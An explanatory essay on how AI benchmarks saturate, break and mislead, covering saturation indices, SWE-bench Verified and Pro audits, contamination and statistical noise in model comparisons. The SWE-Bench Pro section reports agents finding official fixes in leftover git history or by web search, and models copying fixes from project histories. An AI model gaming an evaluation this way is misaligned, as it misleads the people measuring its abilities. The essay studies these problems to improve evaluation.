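The study also found that older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, but the trend was not statistically significant. Among benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9% had an index of at least 0.7, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The average index was 0.51 for the youngest group, 0.52 for the middle group and 0.60 for the oldest. If each age group held twenty benchmarks, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 16 percentage points between two groups, and the observed difference is less than 12.

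Age had a more consistent effect in a regression that accounted for several properties at once. According to the paper's introduction, age "strongly" predicts saturation, but the simple comparison doesn't support a claim that strong. The sample could also hide part of an age effect, because benchmarks qualified mainly by still appearing in developers' reports. If developers tend to drop tests that no longer separate their models, the old tests in the sample are those that held up best.

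The other consistent predictor was size, with larger tests having a lower index. This correlation is partly built in, because the formula includes the number of questions. If two benchmarks have identical scores and one has four times as many questions, the larger one automatically gets the lower index. The correlation therefore isn't independent evidence that larger tests last longer. Writing more questions is still good advice, because a larger test can detect smaller differences between models.

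Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference to saturation. Akhtar and colleagues reject the hypothesis that public tests saturate faster, and conclude that benchmark creators shouldn't rely on secrecy. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study can't rule out a large benefit. Even if privacy halved the chance of saturation from one in two to one in four, two or more of four private tests would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, and the private group would look no better than the public one.

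A private test stops models from memorising the answers, but if developers make honest progress on the task, their models will eventually cluster near the top of that test too. Keeping the test secret still helps people trust a high score.

Multiple-choice tests were about as durable as tests with open answers. Tests with questions built from templates did not differ significantly from tests with freely written questions. Multilingual tests looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average, which may explain the difference.

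Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, and according to the paper's abstract, expert curation affects resilience. The body of the paper qualifies this claim, because crowdsourced tests were older and the groups are hard to compare fairly. Benchmarks with known faults, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, were more saturated, but they were also older, at 51.5 months on average compared with 30.9 for the rest. Older tests have had more people looking for their faults.

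### Do benchmarks wear out faster than they used to?

Many people believe that benchmarks now saturate faster than they used to. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation* states that the time from a benchmark's creation to its saturation has "dramatically reduced", and contrasts recent tests with MNIST and ImageNet, which researchers have used for more than a decade. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, a discussion among researchers who study AI progress, one speaker describes the pessimistic case that FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took a lot of effort to build and was meant to last, but seemed to be approaching saturation within one or two years. New benchmarks of this kind can cost millions of dollars, so a short life would make them hard to justify.

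The useful lives of benchmarks may well be getting shorter, but nobody has measured this properly. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) decline to estimate how long benchmarks last and write that whether their useful lives are shortening "remains an empirical question". Answering it would require a definition of usefulness fixed before researchers look at the data, dated score histories, and estimates of the uncertainty in each score.

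No large existing dataset has both uncertainty estimates and full leaderboard histories. Akhtar and colleagues provide uncertainty estimates but only one snapshot of each leaderboard, so their data can't show when a benchmark became saturated. Ott and colleagues provide histories, but only of record scores, so their data can't show how close the next four models were.

Informal comparisons also mix definitions of saturation, since some people mean that models beat humans and others mean that the top models' scores cluster together. By the human standard, GPQA Diamond was saturated at least a year before the last large improvement in scores. GLUE lasted little more than a year by the same standard, so short benchmark lifespans don't look new.

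People also tend to remember the long-lived tests. MNIST and ImageNet are famous partly because they lasted, while most benchmarks from the same years have been forgotten. A list of recent benchmarks that have saturated has the opposite bias. Any benchmark from 2025 that had saturated by December 2026 must have lasted less than two years, and the list leaves out those that hadn't saturated by then.

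Individual cases are at best weak evidence of how fast tests saturate. On the MATH problems, the best score in the original 2021 paper was 6.9%, and by 2025 a model had scored 99.2% on the 500-question version. Scores on GPQA Diamond rose from 38.8% in November 2023 to 96.3% in the autumn of 2026. The rise took about four years on MATH and about three on GPQA, but GPQA started much higher.

The best support for the common belief may come from the youngest group of benchmarks in Akhtar and colleagues' study. In more than two-fifths of them, the top models' scores were already clustered within two years of the benchmark's release. But there is no comparable figure for, say, 2015, and a different exponent would change the share.

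### Deciding when to retire a test

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that creators decide, when designing a benchmark, what to do once its top models are statistically indistinguishable, such as revising, expanding or retiring it. They also want leaderboards to show the spread of scores among the leaders, with confidence intervals, so that anyone can see when this happens.

Used alone, that trigger would retire some tests too early. The top-five scores that Akhtar and colleagues list for GPQA Diamond give a saturation index of 0.88, which is "high". (Their table gives the benchmark 564 questions, but it has 198. With 564, the index would be 0.80, still "high".) Someone following the rule would have dropped the test then. But the later record of 96.3% is 8.6 points above the old one, or about 17 more questions, and chance would rarely produce a difference that large if the two sets of scores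 are comparable. A test that can't rank this year's top models may still show that next year's are better. A sensible rule would also require scores to be near the test's ceiling, and somebody would have to check the remaining questions by hand to find that ceiling.

Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, has a much more concrete rule for individual tasks. Its maintainers call a task saturated when every model in the latest generation, from every model family and size class, solves it five times out of five. For version 4.0 they removed eight tasks. Two were saturated, two had publicly available solutions, two made models refuse, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. They also fixed 19 others.

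The rule is cautious and saves computing time, but it doesn't make a test better at separating models. In the example with 500 questions, the two models answer 450 and 435 correctly. If both solve the same 300 easy questions, removing those leaves 150 and 135 out of 200. The order and the 15-question gap stay the same, but the saturation index falls from 0.91 to 0.82. An organiser could therefore improve a benchmark's index by deleting questions that had no effect on the ranking. Better separation comes from the tasks that replace the old ones, and Terminal-Bench's maintainers are asking for harder and more varied tasks.

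Their version numbers show whether earlier results are still valid after an update. When the tasks or the agents' resources change, the first number goes up and everybody has to run the models again. If only the grading changes, the second number goes up and organisers can regrade the old answers. If only the third number changes, earlier results still stand. Scores from versions 3.0 and 4.0 therefore aren't comparable.

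Another common remedy is to replace old questions with new ones of about the same difficulty. This helps keep leaked answers from affecting scores, but models can still score close together, as they do on LiveBench.

In practice the decision often belongs to whoever runs a popular index. Artificial Analysis (2026) combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index, and on 4 September 2026 it removed GPQA Diamond. The announcement praised the test as "exceptional" and said it was now saturated, without giving a threshold. By then the case was strong. The top three entries on the company's results page were 96.3%, 96.1% and 95.3%, and the highest two came from the same model at different settings. The best model was missing only about seven questions out of 198, and the difference between the first and third entries was about two questions. Using those three entries, the index formula gives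 0.98 by default, which is "very high", and 0.78 with every question counted, which is still "high". (The repeated model flatters the case a little, since the third-best *different* model may be further behind.)

Artificial Analysis had also delayed changes to keep the index stable while several companies released major models, then brought forward part of a planned overhaul because progress was so fast. The same update added two harder tests of professional work and doubled the weight of private tests to 40% to make the results harder for developers to game. Removing a test or changing the weights can also move models up or down the ranking, which is a good reason to avoid such changes during a launch.

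Artificial Analysis's published version history shows how quickly the tests in an index can change. The company dropped MATH-500 in August 2025, and MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench in January 2026. AIME 2025, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, lasted about five months, and IFBench, a test of following instructions, lasted about ten. The history doesn't include reasons, so the dropped tests weren't necessarily saturated. AIME 2025 had replaced the 2024 contest, which suggests that some tests are dropped because a newer edition comes out.

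Still, none of the tests in the index in September 2025 remained there in its original form by November 2026. The October overhaul replaced Humanity's Last Exam, the paper's example of a benchmark showing little sign of saturation, with a newer version of 1,000 questions.

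## Broken questions and leaked answers: the SWE-bench tests, 2023 to 2026

Besides producing clustered scores, a test can fail by marking good answers wrong or bad answers right, or because models saw its questions and answers during training, which is called *contamination*. The SWE-bench family of coding tests has had all of these problems, and several groups have checked its tasks one by one to measure how serious the problems are.

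### How SWE-bench marks a fix

To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) to 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They kept 2,294 that the projects had accepted, that resolved a reported problem (an "issue") and that came with tests. At least one test had to fail before the change and pass after it.

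The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code, 438,000 lines on average, and writes a fix without seeing the tests. The scoring program runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the original programmer's change and passed after it, and checks whether the problem is gone. The second group, typically about 50 tests, passed both times and checks that the fix hasn't broken anything else. A fix counts only if every test passes, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96%.

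Grading models with a project's own tests is inexpensive and objective, but programmers write those tests to check one particular change, often after a discussion that isn't in the issue. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. In the issue, a user points out that a function ignores one of its settings and asks whether they have missed something. The hidden test requires a two-sentence warning that the maintainers worked out later, so a model would have to guess it word for word.

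### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI and the SWE-bench team responded with SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. They had 93 developers examine 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three reviewing each task, and discarded a task if any of them found a serious fault. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. The screening eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became the new test. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2% on it, compared with 16% on the original. Some of the increase came from the new test's easier tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of equal difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible ones.

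The developers graded each task on whether its description was too vague and whether its tests would reject valid solutions. They could mention other problems in a free-text box, but the screening had no systematic check for tests that accept wrong fixes. OpenAI was worried about underestimating what models could do and designed the screening to catch faults that lower scores, so weak tests could easily pass it.

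### The audit of February 2026

The record on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the slow progress. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 82 of these tasks (59.4%) had serious faults. In 49, the tests required details of the original programmer's solution ("narrow" tests). In 26, they checked for behaviour not specified in the task description ("wide" tests). The other seven had assorted problems.

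One of the narrow tests comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The issue is a request for pylint's diagrams of program structure to use type hints, which are notes stating what kind of value a variable holds. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the issue, but the hidden test file imports it. If a model solves the problem without a function of that name, the test file fails to load, and the solution fails before its behavior is tested.

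The example of a wide test comes from sympy, an algebra library. The original pull request fixed three bugs, but the task describes only one of them, and the tests check all three.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, where one would expect many of the faults. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, still well above the earlier estimate of 5–10% given on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score more than 83.6%, and the record of 80.9% would have been close to that limit.

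### Leaked answers

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, with the help of memorized information. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests need a setting called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1 or 4.2.

OpenAI then gave GPT-5 the official fixes and had it question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task for up to 15 turns each. Each model could reproduce the official fix, or details of the description word for word, for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identifier.

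So each of these models had seen some of the test in training. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks they had seen or how many points this added to their scores, and the other evidence is mixed. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, reasoned that if contamination mattered, the best agents should do better on older pull requests. They found no such effect (a correlation of −0.07, which chance could easily produce). But SWE-bench came out in 2023, so a recent model could have been trained on every task, old or new. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which models that had read only the issue text named the faulty file 76% of the time on Verified and 53% of the time on unfamiliar projects. Part of that gap may come from ordinary knowledge of famous projects, which an experienced Django programmer would also have.

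Contamination makes faulty tasks worse. When a task's description leaves out something the tests require, a model that remembers the official fix can supply it. OpenAI found signs that models that had seen a task were more likely to solve it for this reason. A task that was unfair to every model in 2024 could therefore, by 2026, be measuring which models had memorised the answer.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

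### SWE-Bench Pro

The company Scale AI had released Pro in September 2025. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, designed it to avoid the known faults. The open-source tasks come from projects with "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who builds on the code to share their work on the same terms. Deng and colleagues hoped this would keep the code out of commercial training data. They added a list of requirements to each task and, where necessary, the names that the tests expect. Reviewers removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad. The official fixes are also larger, averaging 107 lines across four files, compared with 33 lines across fewer than two files in the original SWE-bench.

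SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks, 858 that Scale AI holds back to check later for overfitting, and 276 built from private code that it bought from start-ups. In the first results, GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the start-up tasks. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of company code, but a model familiar with the public code would show the same gap.

The public scores then climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. (The starting figure is lower than GPT-5's 41.8%, probably because of the agent software around the model. The Center for AI Safety found gaps of 4 to 25 points between two such set-ups in CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.)

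In July 2026, five months after recommending SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI published an audit of it. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed every flagged task and together counted 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the true number could be higher.

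The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one broken task from OpenLibrary, a library-catalogue project. The task description asks for a single space, but the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

### How 80% fits with 30% broken

The best model scored 80.3%, failing 144 of the 731 tasks. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, nobody could score more than 70%, so some broken tasks must be passable. Even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks, the model passed 56 of the 200 broken tasks on the lower count and 105 of the 249 on the higher one.

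Weak tests can explain only some of the broken tasks that the best model passed. These tests barely check the feature, so an incomplete fix can pass, which raises scores. OpenAI's agents put only 4.1% of the benchmark in this category, about 30 tasks, and the engineers put 9.4% there, about 69. Both numbers are smaller than the minimum number of broken tasks that the best model passed, so it must also have passed some tasks whose tests were too strict or whose descriptions were incomplete or misleading.

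A model could sometimes do that by using the surrounding code to guess a name the tests expect. It may also remember the official fix, although OpenAI found less evidence of this on Pro than on Verified. Or it may look up the answer. CAIS found that some set-ups left the project's full change history on the machine, including the later commit with the fix, and that agents used ordinary commands to find the fix. Agents also searched the web for the corrected code. CAIS now hides the history and blocks access to GitHub, but warns that more capable models may find other ways to get the answer.

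### Which faults change the order

A faulty test can produce bad scores and still rank models correctly. Let *t* be the share of tasks a model really solves, *a* the share of its wrong fixes that the tests accept, and *b* the share of its correct fixes that they reject. The measured score is

$$s = (1-b)\,t + a\,(1-t)$$

If *a* and *b* are the same for every model, the gap between two measured scores is the real gap multiplied by (1 − *a* − *b*). The measured gap is therefore smaller, but the better model still scores higher.

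Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark, had an AI judge check agents' work on 30 random Pro tasks. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, it estimated *a* at 8.5% and *b* at 24%. With those rates a real 10-point lead would appear as about 7 points. But suppose two models each really solve 70% of the tasks, and one of them remembers enough of the expected names to lose only 15% of its correct fixes. The scores would then be about 56% and 62%, a clear win for the model with the better memory. (Datacurve's rates can't be right for the very best models, because they would cap scores at 76%.)

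Faults in a benchmark change its ranking only if they affect models differently. A task that no model can pass lowers every score by the same amount. On SWE-bench Verified, Liu and colleagues found that the top ten agents all solved the same 285 tasks and that none of them solved another 51. Only the remaining 164 tasks affect how those ten rank, however many faults the others contain.

Weak tests affect models differently because some agents write more careful fixes than others. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to strengthen the tests on Verified. The model first wrote tests for fix-related code that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote plausible but wrong fixes that passed the existing tests, and new tests to catch them. Of 11,041 previously passing fixes from the top 30 agents, 19.8% failed the stronger tests. The average score fell by 14.6 points.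 The leading agent dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth, and the runner-up took the lead with 65.4%.

Earlier checks had found a smaller share of fixes to be wrong. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports two, which found 12.75% for a single early agent and an average of 7.8% for three systems. The estimate depends on what counts as wrong, which can be hard to decide, as the main example in the SWE-ABS paper shows. A Django task asks for a database password to be passed to another program in a new way. Twenty-five fixes passed the original tests but fail when the password is a number instead of text. Yu and colleagues call these fixes incorrect. But their summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so OpenAI's engineers might well have called the new test too wide. Yu and colleagues also found by hand that 53 of their 500 strengthened test sets were too strict,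 and corrected them. Leaving out those 53 tasks reduces the average drop to 11.2 points.

Whichever figure is right, a move from first to fifth is less dramatic than it sounds. All 30 agents changed places, but the rank correlation between the old and new order was 0.82, so the two lists broadly agree. Neighbours in the top 30 typically differ by one task, and Liu and colleagues found that chance could explain the difference between every neighbouring pair. Small corrections can reorder such a list. *UTBoost* (2025) corrected only 169 wrongly accepted fixes on Verified, and 11 of the 45 ranks changed.

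*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* checked for the opposite fault. Removing the tasks its AI auditor considered faulty raised the average score on Verified by 9.9% and changed the ranking again. I don't think anyone can currently say whether Verified scores are too high or too low overall.

### Mislabelled images

Researchers have measured how faults affect rankings more cleanly in image recognition, where a fault is usually just a wrong label. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten popular test sets of images, text and sound. A program flagged doubtful labels, and five paid workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them in the largest sets. The workers confirmed that about half of the labels they reviewed were wrong. The paper estimated that at least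 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, with rates of 0.15% in MNIST, almost 6% in ImageNet and about 10% in QuickDraw, a set of 50 million drawings.

Correcting the labels left the ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged, but on the mislabelled images alone the order nearly reversed. On those images, switching from the wrong labels to the right ones moved NASNet, a large network, from first to 29th and ResNet-18, a small one, from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks are better at learning the labellers' habits, including their mistakes.

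Whether this matters for the whole ranking depends on how common the mistakes are. After ambiguous images are removed, 2.9% of the images in the ImageNet test have a clearly better label than the original. Northcutt and colleagues simulated noisier tests by removing correctly labelled images at random. Once mislabelled images made up about 9% of the test, ResNet-18 gave more right answers than the larger ResNet-50, but ResNet-50 still scored higher on the original labels.

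At least 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, which is well past that point, and its leaders' scores are much closer together than those of the two networks. The comparison is loose, because a faulty coding task usually rejects right answers, whereas a wrong label rewards a particular wrong answer. But a model that has memorised the official fix has the same kind of advantage as NASNet, since both do well by matching the mistakes in the answer key.

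### Who did the checking

OpenAI, which sells coding models that customers compare on these tests, helped create Verified, recommended Pro and then abandoned both. It had something to gain from dropping Pro. Artificial Analysis had already removed Pro from its Coding Agent Index in mid-June 2026, after finding that some models had copied fixes from the projects' histories. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on Pro and 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. Replacing Pro with Datacurve's DeepSWE raised Codex's index score from 65 to 76, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

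The findings themselves hold up fairly well, though. OpenAI first found evidence of contamination in its own models, and the AI auditor from *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* flagged both the pylint and sympy tasks as seriously faulty without access to OpenAI's post.

Outside criticism of Pro also came much earlier than OpenAI's. The day after OpenAI recommended the test, an independent reviewer posted an audit of 100 random Pro tasks, done with the help of Anthropic's Claude, and judged Pro much worse than Verified. The main complaints were tests that hardly checked the requested feature and requirement lists full of details that no test checks. One task asks for a way to let users register without an email address, but its tests always supply one. Another comes from a project where a bug made "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The project later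 fixed the bug, but the benchmark kept the old tests, so a correct solution fails.

This audit put more weight on weak tests than OpenAI's did, and differences in how the two were set up probably explain much of the gap. OpenAI's filter relied partly on records of how models had failed, which would tend to select tests that are too strict. A random sample also includes tasks that every model passes, which are more likely to have weak tests. OpenAI's agents and engineers also disagreed most about weak tests, which suggests that they are the least certain part of its count.

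Datacurve has an interest in finding faults in SWE-bench Pro, which competes with its own benchmark, DeepSWE. By Datacurve's own measurements, DeepSWE's graders accept 0.3% of wrong fixes and reject 1.1% of correct ones. DeepSWE's design does address the main problems. Epoch AI describes 113 tasks that people wrote from scratch, each with a hand-written checker that tests the program's behavior, regardless of how it was built. Agents also have no internet access.

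OpenAI could most simply settle doubts about its audits by publishing its verdict on each task. It did this in 2024, when it released all the developers' ratings from the screening for Verified, but not for either of the 2026 audits, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. He wants every leaderboard to list what reviewers removed, any unstated requirements in the tests and how the organisers checked for leaks, and to give a second score on any cleaner subset. Companies currently do much less. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it gave a Pro score with a footnote about evidence of memorisation. It also reported 73.1% on a new in-house coding test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but gave no scores for other companies' models and didn't describe the tasks.

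## Random variation in a single comparison

A test with sound questions and no leaked answers can still rank the weaker model first by chance. Suppose one model scores 82% and another 80% on 500 questions. The scores would change slightly if someone repeated the comparison, and the 2-point gap means little if changes that large are common.

### Where chance comes in

Chance affects a comparison through the draw of test questions, the random numbers that training starts from, the order in which a model sees its training examples and, usually, the search for good settings.

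A trained language model normally picks each word at random from a list of likely ones, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how often it picks a less likely one. It can therefore get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. If a second language model grades the answers, its marks can vary in the same way. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred language models, deals with this by making the grader always choose its most likely word. That removes nearly all the randomness in the grading, but it doesn't correct errors the grader makes consistently.

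The computer used for a test can also affect the score. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous machine set-ups. This isn't strictly chance, because the person running the test chooses the machine, but a reader who doesn't know the set-up can't tell it from chance. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers ran the tasks with plenty of spare time and memory, then set limits that did not affect the scores, and agents now time out less often.

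Which of these sources of variation matter depends on the claim. When someone tests a finished language model, its training is over, so only the questions, the sampling of answers, the grader and the machine can vary. A claim that one model beats another has to hold up across variation in those four. Comparing training methods also requires accounting for variation in training, because each trained model is only one of many that a method could have produced.

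### The standard error

Suppose a model has probability *p* of answering a randomly drawn question correctly, and give each answer a 1 or a 0. The average is *p*. The *variance* is the average squared distance from that average. Right answers, which turn up with probability *p*, lie 1 − *p* away from it, and wrong answers lie *p* away, so the variance of one answer is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

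If the *n* questions are independent, their variances add up, and the number of right answers has variance *np*(1 − *p*). The score is that number divided by *n*, which divides the variance by *n*². Taking the square root gives the standard error:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, and a score of 82% has a standard error of 1.7. The variances of two independent scores add, so the gap between them has a standard error of √(1.8² + 1.7²), or about 2.5 points. The observed gap of 2 points is smaller than one standard error.

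A *95% confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If somebody repeated the test many times with new questions and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of them would contain the true gap. Here the interval runs from −2.9 to +6.9 points, so the data are compatible with the second model being better.

The standard error of a score shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. Scores on small tests are therefore very imprecise. For example, Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, and the score of a model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

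The formula assumes that questions are independent, but many tests include several questions about the same passage. A model that misunderstands the passage will probably miss several of them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recalculated the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores with a method that accounts for these groups. The standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test, and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which repeats the same maths problems in several languages.

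### Comparing the models question by question

The standard error of 2.5 points treats the models as if each had taken a different test. But they answered the same questions, so their answers can be set side by side:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 390 | 20 |
| First model wrong | 10 | 80 |

On 470 questions the models got the same result, and these don't help to tell them apart. If the two are equally good, each of the other 30 is like a coin toss over which model wins it. The difference between wins and losses then has a variance of 30, and dividing the observed difference by its standard error gives

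$$z = \frac{20-10}{\sqrt{20+10}} \approx 1.8$$

The standard error of the gap has fallen from 2.5 to 1.1 percentage points, but the gap is still just short of the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. Thirty fair coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10, in either direction, about one time in ten. This is suggestive evidence that the first model is better, whereas comparing the two overall scores gave hardly any.

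Pairing helps because some questions are hard for almost every model. If the models took separate tests, one of them might get the harder paper. When both answer the same questions, that luck affects both scores and disappears when one subtracts them. Write *x* for a model's chance of getting a particular question right. Miller's formula is then

$$\text{Var}_{\text{paired}} = \text{Var}_{\text{unpaired}} - \frac{2\,\text{Cov}(x_A, x_B)}{n}$$

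The covariance is large when the models tend to miss the same questions. If their mistakes were independent, the two models in the example would disagree on about 154 questions, with the first right on 82 and the second right on 72. The scores would still be 82% and 80%, but *z* would be only 0.8, as in the unpaired calculation. The number of disagreements can't be calculated from the two scores alone, so Miller recommends that reports also give the paired difference and its standard error.

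Most pairs of models probably disagree more than these two. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compared every pair in a group of models and found that on many tests, including SWE-bench Verified, the variance of a paired gap is about the same as the variance of one model's score. The gap in the example would then have a standard error of 1.8 points, which corresponds to about 80 disagreements. If those split 45 to 35, *z* would be 1.1.

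In Miller's made-up example, one model leads another by 2.5 points on MATH but trails it by 3.1 on HumanEval and 2.7 on MGSM. A reader counting wins would choose the second model, but only the MATH result is hard to explain by chance. MATH has 5,000 problems, and the confidence interval for the lead runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points. HumanEval has 164 problems, and its interval runs from 7.2 points behind to 1.0 ahead. The MGSM interval also includes zero.

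Researchers can also calculate how large a gap a test could detect before they run it. Under Miller's assumptions, a test needs about 1,000 independent questions to detect a true 3-point gap four times out of five. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so with one answer to each, the gap has to be about 13 points to be detected as often. With ten answers per question, a gap of 7.5 points is enough.

With a threshold of 1.96, about one in twenty comparisons between equally good models will still show a significant difference. Dehghani and colleagues point out that when papers compare scores without a significance test, a new method that is no better than the old one will eventually score higher.

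### Training the same method again

The best-known demonstrations of seed variation come from reinforcement learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times to make a simulated robot run, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a standard test found the difference statistically significant (*t* = −9.09, *p* = 0.0016).

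This was alarming because papers in the field often averaged five runs or fewer. However, there are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and most would presumably produce a smaller difference. The demonstration shows that five runs can mislead, but not how often they do. Perhaps more usefully, the paper also reports that one algorithm scored 44% higher than another on a simulated walking task, with a confidence interval from 81% lower to 112% higher.

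Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured each source of chance variation separately. For each of five tasks, including image classification on CIFAR-10 and the GLUE task RTE, they retrained the model 200 times per source while holding everything else constant. The choice of which examples went into training and testing caused the most variance. Random starting weights generally caused less than half as much, and repeating the search for settings caused about as much as the starting weights. On the three classification tasks, the variation from the choice of examples closely matched the formula √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the model's accuracy and *n* is the number of test examples. The combined variation from all sources was about as large as the typical published improvement.

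In the same paper, Bouthillier and colleagues simulated picking a winner from one run of each method. This approach picked a winner about 10% of the time when there was no real difference, and missed about 75% of the improvements worth having. They recommend measuring how often method A beats method B across paired runs, and accepting A only if that rate is clearly above 50% and could plausibly be 75% or more. This rule picked a winner about 5% of the time when the methods were equal, and missed about 30% of real improvements.

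Researchers usually repeat only the random starting weights, and the paper explains why this achieves little. If *k* runs share the same data split and the same settings, their errors are correlated. Write σ² for the variance of one run and ρ for the correlation. The variance of the average is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

More runs shrink the first term but not the second. With ρ at 0.5, a hundred runs are about as good as two fully independent repetitions. In the experiments, varying only the starting weights never did better than that. Also varying the data split and the other random choices lowered the correlation without more computation.

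In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran five well-known algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. Published papers had mostly used three or five runs and reported the median score across games. By drawing small groups from the 100 runs, they showed how much this median can vary by chance. It became reasonably stable only with 50 to 100 runs, and even with 100 runs, two evaluations of the same algorithm could differ by 20%. The published ranking of two algorithms, OTR and DER, was probably the wrong way round. On another set of games, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how likely each algorithm was to beat the one it supposedly improved on. Several of these estimates were between 50% and 70%, where 50% means no difference.

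There is less evidence for language models, because few groups can afford to train a large one twice. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to an existing set of small models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes. Training was highly consistent across seeds, apart from a few outlier runs. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of the same set-up had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over a range of tasks. But on a grammar test, the estimated benefit of the method being studied ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed.

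Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, can be much less stable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning recipe with different seeds, each time scoring the model's most likely answers to the same 1,000 test questions. The scores varied roughly twice as much as the ±3.4 points expected from the choice of questions. An error bar based on the size of the test would therefore have been far too narrow for a claim about the recipe.

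### Testing the same model again

The noise in a finished model's score depends heavily on the length of the test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 seeds each. Scores for the same model differed by up to 15 points on a mathematics contest with 30 questions and up to 13 points on one with 40. *Jais 3* reports three runs of each model, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point. The least stable result came from a test with 100 questions, where the standard deviation between runs averaged 3.1 points.

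Chance can affect scores more when tasks are long. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two different programs to connect each model to its tools and two temperatures. They ran each set-up ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up.

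Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most likely next token (word fragment), did not remove the variation. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the calculations, and one changed token can lead an agent to take different actions. In one pair of runs, a model working on Django's Paginator class wrote identical reasoning for the first 93 tokens. Then one run searched a single file and the other searched a whole folder. The first put its code in the wrong place and failed, and the second solved the task.

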